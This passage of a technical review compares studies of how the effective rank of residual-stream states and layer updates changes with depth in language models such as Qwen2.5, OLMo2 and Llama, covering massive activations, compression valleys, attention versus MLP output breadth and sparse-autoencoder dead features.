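Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the first and last phases need a nearly fixed number of layers, and that deeper models spend most of their extra layers on the middle phase. This describes Qwen2.5 well, where going from 28 to 64 layers adds about four layers to the first phase, 32 to the middle and none to the last. It describes OLMo2 less well, where going from 16 to 64 layers adds about 12, 30 and 5. OLMo2's first phase grows at least as fast as it would if it always took up a fifth of the network, and only its last phase grows more slowly than the network as a whole.

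The Qwen2.5 lines are also fitted to only three depths, because the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers. Across both families, the fit for the start of the last phase has an $R^2$ of 0.993, but much of that is because the boundary has to lie in the second half of the network, which tends to put it at a later layer in deeper models. Placing the boundary at random in the second half of each of these eight models would typically give an $R^2$ of around 0.8.

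Smoothing could help produce a last phase of constant width, because it spreads a sudden drop over the same number of layers in every model. If the similarity stayed flat until a single drop between the last two layers, the method would start the last phase five layers before the end of a 28-layer model and six before the end of a 64-layer one. (This assumes that the smoothing mirrors the curve at its ends, a common default.) This artificial last phase would average 16% of depth over the eight models. The reported average is 21%, so the real drop probably takes more than one step, but the smoothed curve doesn't show how many.

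A measurement with no smoothing and no forced boundary gives better evidence for a short final stretch. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5 models and found the layer where the divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones fell below half its maximum. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, models with 28, 28, 48 and 64 layers had 7, 4, 7 and 3 layers remaining after that point. The two 28-layer models were versions specialised for mathematics. The number of remaining layers doesn't grow with depth, which supports a last phase with a roughly fixed number of layers in this family.

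The role of the additional middle layers is less clear. Lombardo and colleagues describe them as extra capacity for sorting candidate tokens, but these layers might instead do the same work in smaller steps. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), the first and last layers turn the state by nearly a right angle, while most middle layers turn it by small angles of similar size. The average turn is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so steps are about half as large on average in a model with twice as many layers.

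Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by training linear maps from the states of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This would imply that the first and last phases are longer in the deeper model too, but they could still span the same number of layers in both models, because a mismatch of a few layers at either end would be hard to see in this comparison.

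### Length and direction of the updates

Updates get longer throughout the network, and their length grows up to tenfold in the last phase. Since effective rank ignores overall scale, the growth in length and the fall in rank are separate findings. They suggest that late layers write much larger updates, but along fewer directions.

A longer update doesn't necessarily change the state proportionally more, because the state grows too. If an update grows from 2 to 3 while the state grows from 10 to 30, the relative change falls from 20% to 10%. Csordás and colleagues measured this ratio in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. If Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 behave the same way, many layers in the middle phase write along many directions while changing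 the state relatively little.

The absolute cosine between an update and the state it is added to is small at every depth, as it is between random vectors in thousands of dimensions. The small cosines alone don't show that layers in the first phase add new directions to the stream, which is how Lombardo and colleagues interpret them. If the states at different token positions point all around a plane, and a layer adds to each one a vector at right angles to it within that plane, every cosine is zero but the states still span only two dimensions. The rising state rank is better evidence that the early layers add directions.

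*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) examined sixteen language models and found that updates from different layers are correlated with one another. A layer whose updates are nearly perpendicular to the current state may therefore still repeat much of what other layers write.

The absolute value of the cosine between an update and the state doesn't show whether the update strengthens the state or cancels part of it. Csordás and colleagues kept the sign and found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a few layers and then mostly negative until about the middle of the network, where it turns positive again. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5. On HellaSwag, the cosine changed from negative to positive at 61% of depth in both 28-layer models, 58% in the 48-layer model and 69% in the 64-layer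 model.

This change of sign falls inside the middle phase, which on average runs from 20% to 79% of depth. The phase therefore seems to combine two kinds of layer, one that mostly cancels parts of the state and one that mostly reinforces it. The change may also help explain why the absolute cosine is lowest there, since an average that goes from negative to positive has to pass through zero. It occurs at a fairly constant share of depth, whereas the last phase in Qwen2.5 has a constant number of layers, so a single rule for scaling with model depth wouldn't fit both.

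The relative lengths of the attention and MLP outputs differ most between the two families in the first phase. In Qwen2.5, the MLP output is 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as the attention output, while in OLMo2 the two are closer. This difference is more likely due to OLMo2's normalisation of sublayer outputs, which limits how far the two lengths can differ, than to the parallel design that Lombardo and colleagues cite. OLMo2 runs its attention and MLP sublayers one after the other. In both families, the lengths are more balanced in the middle phase, and the MLP output is longer in the last phase.

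### Evidence from other models

Lombardo and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all of each layer's weights for every token. They left mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of the weights for each token, to future work.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a replication in another model family, with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They state their formula, subtract the mean, leave out the special token at the start of each text and remove extreme outliers. Their estimates are also very stable. Across five separate samples of 10 million tokens, the effective rank of one layer's attention output averaged 2,523, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

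For the states, they found effective ranks of 3,664, 3,611 and 3,634 out of a possible 4,096 at layers 7, 15 and 23 (counting from zero). This agrees with the flat curve that Lombardo and colleagues found after the first phase.

The evidence on updates is less direct, because Wang and colleagues measured the attention and MLP outputs separately, and the rank of their sum can differ from the rank of either. The effective rank of the attention output rises from 2,351 at layer 7 to 2,506 at layer 15 and 2,654 at layer 23, so it is still growing about three-quarters of the way through the network. The MLP output has a low rank only in the last two layers. If the MLP dominates the late updates in Llama as it does in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, the rank of the whole update probably falls at the end in Llama too. But the fall might cover only the last two of the 32 layers, rather than the last fifth.

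The effective rank of updates could fall in the last layers because the weights there allow writing along only a few directions. Diehl Martinez and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the weights that write to the residual stream in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smaller models, it tended to decline in the later layers over the course of training. In the larger ones, it settled early in training in every layer. If the same is true of the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, which all have at least a billion parameters, their last layers could write along many more directions than they use, and the fall would depend on what those layers compute from the text.

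## Why do other measurements show a fall and then a rise?

When researchers take all the rows of the matrix from a single prompt, the rank of the states often drops in the middle layers and recovers near the end, a pattern called the compression valley. Lombardo and colleagues measured over a large corpus and found instead that the rank rises early and then stays level. Much of the difference probably comes from massive activations, the vectors with extremely large norms that many models have at one position, usually the first token.

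Skean and colleagues described the valley in Pythia models, where it deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models. The curve was flatter in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. A vision transformer trained to predict the next patch of an image also had a valley, so Skean and colleagues attributed the valley to next-item prediction. They think this kind of prediction pushes a model to discard detail in its middle layers. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) found a similar fall and rise on multiple-choice prompts in 14 models.

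### Massive activations

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write huge values into a few coordinates of the residual stream, which carries them forward. Near the end, one or more sublayers cancel them by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In between, the values each sublayer adds to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there.

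In Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models in Lombardo's study, the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 write the large vector. The MLP of layer 27 and the attention sublayer of layer 28, the last layer, remove it. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B, the MLP of layer 5 writes it and sublayers in the last four layers remove it.

Sun and colleagues also worked out why so few tokens are affected. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP that writes the large values is roughly quadratic. Its output in the affected coordinates is proportional to $(s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised state and $s$ is a fixed direction that these coordinates share. The output is therefore enormous only for the few tokens whose state lies close to $s$.

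Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that in Qwen3-4B the vector appears at layer 7 and then keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers. It is also nearly the same for different texts, even when their first words differ. In a model that starts every text with the same special token, the vector would have to be the same, because the first position can't attend to later ones. But Qwen3-4B has no such token, so the similarity across texts shows that the vector carries very little information about the text.

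### How one long row lowers the rank

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a sufficiently long row must produce a valley in the entropy. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the largest singular value of the matrix of states for one prompt:

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

$M$ is the squared length of the first token's state, and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the state $x_i$ and the first token's state, then

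$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

$\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squares one can get by projecting every row onto a single direction. Projecting onto the first token's direction gives $M$ from the first row and $\alpha R$ from the rest, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least $M + \alpha R$.

The squared singular values add up to $M + R$, so the largest one is at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$ of the total. As $M$ grows, this share approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0, regardless of the other tokens.

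For example, suppose the first token's state has length 100, the other 99 tokens' states have length 1, and all 100 states are perpendicular to one another. Then $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 99 and $\alpha$ is 0, so a single direction holds 99% of the squared total.

| Matrix | Squared effective rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 99 tokens of length 1 | 99 | 99 |
| The same, plus one token of length 100 | 1.1 | 19.7 |
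| The same 100 tokens, after subtracting their mean | 1.1 | 19.5 |

The 99 ordinary tokens still point in 99 different directions, but the measurement barely reflects this because the long row dominates it. The effect is much stronger with squared singular values, which Skean and Queipo-de-Llano both use. Subtracting the mean hardly helps, because the large vector appears at only one of the 100 positions. This may be why Eliasof, who does subtract the mean, still found a fall and then a rise.

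The theorem holds for any matrix with a long row, so to apply it to transformers, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to show that real first tokens are long enough. In Pythia 410M, averaged over 100 texts, the theorem's upper limit on entropy nearly matched the measured entropy in the middle layers but was loose in the early layers, before the large vector appears. They also found that $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$ throughout the valley, so nearly all of the drop came from the first token's length rather than its alignment with other tokens.

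### Evidence that massive activations cause the valley

The same team measured models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They ran six models, including Pythia, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems, and got similar results on code, web text and harder mathematics. The evidence for the largest models is more limited, because the team tested the three with 70 billion parameters or more on a single problem.

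In the six models, the length of the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and entropy dropped at the same layers. The layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Most of the change happens in one or two abrupt jumps, so the correlation mainly indicates that both quantities jump at the same layers. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first token's vector is very long at almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate.

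Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance in a different way. Its token vectors start out long, and the early layers shorten all of them except the first. The theorem also covers this case, because it depends on the ratio of $M$ to $R$.

An intervention gives stronger evidence than the correlation. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers stopped the first layer's MLP from adding its output at the first token but not at other positions. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the valley disappeared, with entropy staying at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their large vectors in several steps. Removing one step made the valley shallower, and removing all of them eliminated it.

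It is unclear how far the rank recovered in Llama 3 8B, because the paper gives these entropies in bits but labels similar curves as normalised. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to a squared effective rank of 1.4. If 0.5 instead means half the maximum possible entropy, the rank for a 200-token prompt would be about 14.

The intervention also doesn't show whether the other tokens' states are compressed in the unaltered model, because removing the large vector changes what those tokens receive through attention and could therefore change their states. A cleaner check is to run the unaltered model and delete the first token's row before computing the rank. If the fall and rise disappear, they came from that row alone.

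The Llama 3.1 8B measurement by Wang, Ge and colleagues comes close to this check because they left out the starting token and extreme outliers. The rank of the states stayed high through the middle layers. The measurement isn't directly comparable, since they used unsquared singular values and a pooled matrix, but it gives no sign that the model compresses ordinary tokens into a few directions in its middle layers.

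### When pooling hides the valley

Pooling positions from many texts doesn't remove the effect of the first token, because each text adds a long row, and these rows all point in nearly the same direction. Suppose we pool 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each. The first token of every text has the same state, of length 100, and the other states have length 1 and spread evenly over 4,000 directions. The squared effective rank is still 1.1, and the first tokens lower the plain effective rank from 4,000 to about 1,900.

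Longer texts weaken the effect. With 2,048 tokens per text, the plain effective rank would fall only to about 3,500, which might look like a plateau with a shallow dip. But if the first tokens' vectors had length 1,000 instead of 100, the plain effective rank would fall to about 830 even with these longer texts.

Lombardo and colleagues don't state how they treated first tokens, so the plateau in their Qwen2.5 models has at least two possible explanations. They may have excluded or rescaled the first tokens' large vectors, or their texts may have been long enough, and those vectors small enough, to leave only a slight dip. The small dip in the state rank of Qwen2.5-1.5B could be a trace of this fall and rise.

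The OLMo2 models may have no valley. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations depend on the usual arrangement, in which a sublayer normalises its input but adds its output unscaled, and that other arrangements can suppress them. OLMo2 normalises each sublayer's output, which should make it hard for a sublayer to write a vector hundreds of times longer at one position than at the rest. This is an inference from the architecture, and measuring the length of the first token's state at each layer would test it.

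### The mix, compress and refine account

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also proposed that layers play three roles. Early layers, up to about 20% of depth, mix information between tokens. Middle layers, from 20% to 85%, compress the states and mostly stop mixing. Late layers refine individual tokens for prediction. They place the boundaries where the massive activation appears and disappears.

The attention patterns support the claim about mixing. In the early layers, each token spreads its attention over many earlier tokens. This spread, measured by an entropy score, fell from 0.7 or more to between 0.3 and 0.4 once the massive activation appeared. In the middle layers, many attention heads (the parallel units within an attention sublayer) put much of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The vector a head copies from that token is close to zero, so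 attending to it adds almost nothing. In the Llama 3 8B intervention, removing the massive activation also removed the sinks, but in some other models the sinks remained after the valley had gone.

In the late layers, the states of the ordinary tokens grow longer, starting at about 40% to 60% of depth, until the first token's state is less than ten times as long as the rest. Many heads in these layers also switch to attending sharply to the current token or the one before it. This switch is common in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Models without them return to broader mixing.

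The team also trained linear classifiers on the states at different depths, and these did best at 25% to 75% of depth. When the team applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions, the larger models' accuracy stayed flat until about 40% to 60% of depth and then rose sharply. These results fit a shift from general-purpose features to prediction. However, the logit lens can fail on middle layers even when the state already contains the answer, so some of the rise may come from the lens.

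The evidence for compression is weaker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that a few dominant directions preserve high-level context in the middle layers while the model discards redundant information. But the direction that dominates the matrix belongs to the massive activation, which is nearly the same for every text and so can hold little context. A low rank that comes from the first row also doesn't imply that the states at the content positions are simpler, so something else could explain why linear classifiers perform well in these layers.

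The phase boundaries look similar to those of Lombardo and colleagues, whose phases end on average at 20% and 79% of depth. The match at the first boundary may be partly a coincidence, because 20% is roughly the latest that the massive activation appears. In some models it appears in the first layer, which leaves almost no mixing phase.

### How states and updates can diverge

Massive activations may explain how the states could have a valley when the updates don't. A layer writes the large vector once, and the residual stream carries it through every later state. The layers in between don't have to write it again, so it can dominate their states without appearing in their updates.

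We can add two layers to the earlier example. At the start, the first token's vector has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1. An ordinary layer then adds a vector of length 1 at every position, each in a new direction. A final layer removes the large vector from the first position and adds ordinary vectors of length 1 at the others.

| Layer | Squared effective rank of updates | Squared effective rank of states afterwards |
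|---|---|---|
| Writes the large vector | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary layer | 100 | 1.2 |
| Cancels the large vector | 1.1 | Nearly 100 |

So the updates should have a low rank only in layers that write or cancel the large vector, while the states should have a low rank between those layers. In the cancelling layer, the rank of the updates falls and the rank of the states rises.

Skean and colleagues found some evidence for this when they measured entropy at several points inside each layer. The outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers were only mildly compressed, but entropy dropped sharply in the states after those outputs were added. They interpreted this as the residual connections filtering out information. However, a residual connection only adds two vectors, so a simpler explanation is that the old state already contained a massive activation and the new output did not.

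That explanation for the difference between states and updates is still an inference. To test it, researchers could run Qwen2.5 7B on one set of texts and compute the rank of states and updates twice, with and without the first position. When the first position is included, the within-prompt rank of the states should be low from about layer 5 to layer 27, and the rank of the updates should dip around layers 4 and 5 and again at layers 27 and 28. Both effects should mostly disappear when it is excluded. If the states still had a clear valley, the middle layers would be compressing the ordinary tokens as well. Repeating the test with pooled matrices and with both squared and unsquared singular values would show how much those choices affect the results.

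The same test would help explain why the updates' rank falls late in the network. In Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, the layers that cancel the massive activation are in the last phase, where Lombardo and colleagues found that updates become longer and their rank usually falls. Cancelling a massive activation produces a very long update at one position, which would contribute to both the greater length and the lower rank if the team kept first tokens in the data. This explanation is less likely for OLMo2.

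### Two measurements of maps

Two other studies report strong compression, but they measure how layers transform their inputs, so their results can't confirm or contradict a curve for states or updates.

Fernando and Guitchounts found an effective rank of about 7 for the whole stack of layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 for the 42 layers of Gemma 4 E4B. They computed each layer's Jacobian on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, averaged it over the passages and multiplied the averages together. The rank of the combined map falls as it includes more layers, most steeply over the early ones, and doesn't rise again in the later ones.

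They also tested what causes the narrowing. A matrix can be separated into its eigenvalues, which describe stretching and rotation along its eigenvectors, and a remainder that is zero only if the eigenvectors are perpendicular. Removing the remainder from every layer of Llama raised the rank of the whole stack from 7.1 to 45.4. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to about 216. The narrowing therefore depends on the structure that training gave the remainder, not just on its size.

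Fernando and Guitchounts ran only the last token of each passage through each layer, without the other tokens, so it could attend only to itself. Their method leaves out the information that attention brings in from other positions in the full model, where many middle-layer heads attend mainly to the first token. For Llama, they kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the figure of 436 for the last layer alone is close to the highest possible result and could be much too low. The figure for the whole stack should be more reliable, because a few singular values dominate it.

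Taken individually, the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B look less like a bottleneck than the early or late ones. The ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest measures how unevenly the layer stretches different directions. This ratio is around a million in the early layers, 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers and 100,000 to a million in the late layers.

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, found a fall and rise across single layers, using a different kind of map. For each layer, they collected the input and output vectors from 2,000 Wikipedia sequences, subtracted the means and used least squares to find the matrix that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the rank of this matrix was 740 at layer 1 (counting from zero), fell to 323 at layer 3, and climbed steadily to 756 at the last layer.

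Fu and colleagues call this number the effective rank, but it is a count of the singular values above a threshold. They also report the entropy, which converts to a Roy and Vetterli effective rank of 665 at layer 2, 321 at layer 3 and 713 at the last layer. The fall and rise in GPT-2 are therefore not an artefact of the threshold.

A massive activation that passes unchanged from one layer to the next is also a less obvious explanation for this valley. The fitted matrix measures how much each input direction is amplified, so a vector that is equally large before and after a layer doesn't produce a large singular value just because it is long. The paper also describes the vectors as coming from before the residual addition, so they would not include the old state carried over directly. The valley may therefore reflect something about what the middle layers of GPT-2 compute.

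This pattern does not hold in every model, though. The fall was gradual in Llama 3.2 1B and mild in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. RoBERTa, which is bidirectional like BERT, kept a high rank throughout. A linear map also misses much of what the later layers do. In GPT-2, the unexplained part grows from about 11% of the output at the first layer to 38% at the last, if the paper's residual norms are percentages, as Fernando and Guitchounts read them. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that can capture nonlinear relationships, the rank stayed high at every depth.

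### The studies compared

The table covers only results about rank or entropy across depth. "Not in the definition" means that the paper's formula doesn't subtract a mean.

| Study | Object | Rows | Centring | Shape across depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardo and colleagues | Updates | Tokens from a large corpus; matrix size not stated | Not stated | Rises, peaks in the middle, falls late in 7 of 8 models |
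| Lombardo and colleagues | States | Same | Not stated | Rises, then stays roughly level |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | States, without the starting token or extreme outliers | 10 million tokens from many texts | Yes | Level at the three layers compared |
| Skean and colleagues | States | Tokens of one prompt | Not in the definition | Falls, then rises in Pythia; flatter in BERT and Mamba |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | States | Tokens of one prompt | Not in the definition | Falls when the massive activation appears, then rises |
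| Eliasof | States | Tokens of one multiple-choice prompt | Yes, over the prompt | Falls, then rises |
| Fu and colleagues | Linear map fitted to each layer | Tokens from 2,000 sequences | Yes | Falls, then rises in GPT-2; stays high in RoBERTa |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Jacobian from a given layer to the top | None; average of Jacobians at the last token of 1,000 passages | Not applicable | Lowest from the first layer (6.7 in Llama 3.1 8B), highest for the last layer alone |

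## Do attention and MLP sublayers write equally broadly?

In most layers, attention outputs vary along fewer directions than MLP outputs. Wang and colleagues estimate that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the model's width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and residual-stream states. A layer's update is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs, so its effective rank depends on how broadly each sublayer writes, how long the two output vectors are and how much they overlap.

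### The size of the gap

Most of the team's results come from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, in the middle of the network. The table gives middle-layer effective ranks for other models, converted to percentages of each model's width.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English sources | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia 160M, mixed English sources | 57% | 77% | 86% |
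| Pythia 2.8B, mixed English sources | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English sources | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, code from GitHub | 59% | 85% | 49% |

In every row, the effective rank of the attention output is between 66% and 76% of that of the MLP output. The effective rank of the states is less consistent, and it falls below that of the attention output in Qwen3-8B on code and in Qwen3-4B, perhaps because many layers add variance along the same few directions. The gap between attention and MLP therefore holds more generally than the claim that states are close to full rank.

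Effective rank can be high because of thousands of faint directions that hardly matter, so Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs. They kept only the part of a sublayer's output that lies along its top $n$ singular directions, let the rest of the network run, and measured the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token worse. They compared this with the loss when they set the whole output to zero:

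$$\text{fraction of loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}} - \text{loss}_{n}}{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}} - \text{loss}_{\text{original}}}$$

For example, if the loss is normally 2.00, rises to 2.50 when the output is removed, and falls to 2.005 when $n$ directions are restored, those directions recover 99% of the lost performance. At layer 15, recovering more than 99% took 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output (about 1,600 of 4,096), 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the state.

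The two sublayers therefore differ more in how many directions matter for prediction than in effective rank. About 900 of the attention output's roughly 2,500 effective directions contribute almost nothing to prediction, while prediction depends on even some of the MLP output's weakest directions. The number of directions needed could be lower for both, because the test adds directions in order of variance and a different order might recover the loss with fewer.

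The one per cent limit should be more lenient for the state than for a single sublayer's output. Setting the state to zero deletes everything the embedding and the first 16 layers contributed, so the loss should rise far more than when one sublayer's output is missing, and one per cent of that rise allows a larger increase in loss. Even so, the state needed nearly all its dimensions to stay within the limit.

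### Why attention writes narrowly

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads in each layer. At every token position, each head produces 128 numbers, and the model joins the outputs of all heads into a vector of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers. If these vectors are the rows of $Z$, the attention output is $O = ZW^O$, where $W^O$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix called the output projection. Each head's numbers multiply only 128 rows of $W^O$, so everything the head adds to the residual stream lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions.

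Together, the heads have exactly enough dimensions to fill the stream, so any direction they share leaves part of it uncovered. For example, two heads that each write along two directions can cover four, but they cover only three if they have one in common. Even if trained heads share no direction exactly, their subspaces may be partly aligned. The ordinary rank can then stay at 4,096 while the updates become stronger along some directions and weaker along others, which lowers the effective rank.

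Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, reached a similar conclusion from algebra alone. For almost all choices of weights and inputs, a head's subspace keeps its full dimension however specialised the head is, so the combined output loses rank because heads overlap, not because individual heads shrink. The combined rank is at most the number of dimensions the subspaces jointly span. The paper states that the two are equal, but heads that write opposite vectors cancel each other, which also lowers the rank. Cirrincione conjectures that heads have more closely aligned subspaces when their scores depend strongly on both the attending token and the attended token, but does not test this on a trained model.

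The output projection also narrows what the heads supply. To separate its effect, Wang and colleagues took a unit direction $e$ in the residual stream and split the variance of the attention output along it into two factors:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Oe) = \operatorname{Var}(Z\hat v)\,\lVert v\rVert^2, \qquad v = W^O e, \quad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The vector $\hat v$ is the direction in the joined head outputs that determines the output along $e$. The factor $\operatorname{Var}(Z\hat v)$ is the variance of the head outputs along that direction, and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the factor by which the output projection scales that variance.

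Suppose the joined head outputs vary along two perpendicular directions with standard deviations of 3 and 2, and the output projection multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.1. The attention output then has standard deviations of 3 and 0.2. The effective rank falls from 1.96 before the projection to 1.26 after it, so most of the narrowing happens in the projection.

The pattern is similar in Llama 3.1 8B. The variation in the attention output follows that of the heads along the output's strongest directions but drops along its weakest, mainly because the output projection shrinks it there. The effective rank of $O$ is also lower than that of $Z$. A projection that only rotated its input would leave the effective rank unchanged, so the difference must come from unequal scaling.

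Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, save memory by having several heads share the same value vectors, the content that heads copy from other positions. Sharing could make heads' outputs more alike, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 and Pythia don't share value vectors and have the same gap between attention and MLPs. A more likely reason is the number of vectors an MLP can combine. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per internal neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the stream, so the vectors can span the stream even if many of them overlap.

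### Depth and dead features

In Llama 3.1 8B, attention outputs are narrow at every depth, while MLP outputs are narrow only in the last two layers. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a published set of sparse autoencoders for the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, in the hope that each dictionary entry, or feature, corresponds to one concept. The team called a feature dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens. Dead features were most common in the autoencoders for the attention outputs of all layers and for the MLP outputs of the last two.

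The team also trained new autoencoders. The table shows those with 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead features | State: effective rank | State: dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 3,664 | 7% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 3,611 | 46% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 3,634 | 0.3% |

A plausible explanation for the dead features is that features start out pointing in random directions. If the activations barely vary along a feature's direction, the feature rarely ranks among the 32 most active, and it gets no training signal while inactive. Starting all features within the 768 strongest directions of the attention output at layer 15 reduced the number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4, in autoencoders that allowed 50 active features. Starting them in a random subspace made the results worse.

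However, effective rank can't be the only cause. The states at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but 46% of features died at one layer and 0.3% at the other. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, identified another cause: activations with a large mean compared with their variation. A feature with weights $w$ responds to an activation $x$ in proportion to

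$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. If $\mu$ is very long, the constant first term outweighs the second. Features that point away from $\mu$ then never activate, and features that point towards it activate on nearly everything. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, the ratio of the mean's length to the size of the variation had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that never won the competition to be active at the start of training. Subtracting the mean removed these deaths. In ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead features at the start fell from 83% to almost zero.

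Low rank was a separate cause of dead features. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of features were still dead after centring. Equalising the variance across directions reduced this to zero. Simon and colleagues saw many dead features after centring only where the effective rank was below about 2% of the width, far below the 60% for attention outputs. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Simon and colleagues square the singular values and normalise each vector first.

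A large mean might therefore account for some of the dead features in attention outputs, although Simon and colleagues tested states, not attention outputs. Wang and colleagues computed effective rank on centred data, so the mean could not affect it, but they started their autoencoders with all biases at zero, which leaves the mean in the input. Their new starting point could have helped both by moving features towards directions of high variance and by removing any component along the mean that lies outside the 768 chosen directions. Centring the attention outputs while keeping the random starting directions would show how many features die because of low rank alone.

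### Changing the width of the heads

If each head writes into a small subspace, giving a model fewer but wider heads might change how broadly it writes. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi trained models with 0.6 billion parameters and a width of 1,024, using 16 heads of dimension 128, 8 of dimension 256 or 4 of dimension 512. The head dimensions add up to 2,048 in each model, so the attention sublayers had the same number of parameters. The heads varied in only 6 of the 24 layers. The other 18 layers, where tokens attend only to nearby positions, used the same heads in every model.

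At those six layers, the team measured the effective rank of the states before attention, after attention and after the MLP. Models with wider heads generally had higher ranks in the intermediate layers, particularly layers 7 to 19. The difference was present before the models trained on long texts, and it persisted when the team froze the attention weight matrices during that training.

The heads' combined 2,048 dimensions are enough to fill the stream in all three designs, so the number of available dimensions can't explain the extra rank. It has to come from how the trained models use those dimensions. The difference may also arise outside the attention sublayer. The measurements are of states, which contain the output of every earlier layer, and a change in one attention sublayer alters the input to all later MLPs. Measuring the attention and MLP outputs separately would show which became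 broader.

Wider heads also improved retrieval from long texts, though probably not mainly because they write more broadly. The average score on RULER, a set of retrieval tests, rose from 31.3 with heads of dimension 128 to 41.2 with heads of dimension 512. Two further models each widened only one part of the heads. Widening the part that chooses which positions to attend to gave a score of 37.8. Widening the value part, which limits how many directions a head can write along, gave 31.3, the same as with narrow heads. The published rank curves don't include these two models, so it is unclear which part raises the rank of the states.

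The breadth of a sublayer's output also doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers the rank of the states. Eliasof found that attention raised within-prompt rank by about 5% at its lowest point while the MLP lowered it by about 7%, the reverse of what their typical breadth would suggest. By contrast, *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) describes a model with long runs of layers that mostly move information between tokens. The rank of its states fell during these runs and recovered near the expert layers, which function as MLPs. Rank can rise when a narrow output strengthens weak directions, and fall when a broad output mostly cancels what is already there.

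### What one curve for the whole update hides

Lombardo and colleagues report the effective rank of the whole update but not of the attention and MLP outputs separately. The whole update's effective rank can change even if neither sublayer writes more or less broadly. For example, attention could write evenly along 10 directions in every layer and the MLP evenly along 90 others, with the two outputs uncorrelated and only their relative lengths changing between layers.

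| MLP length ÷ attention length | Effective rank of attention output | Effective rank of MLP output | Effective rank of update | Participation ratio of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
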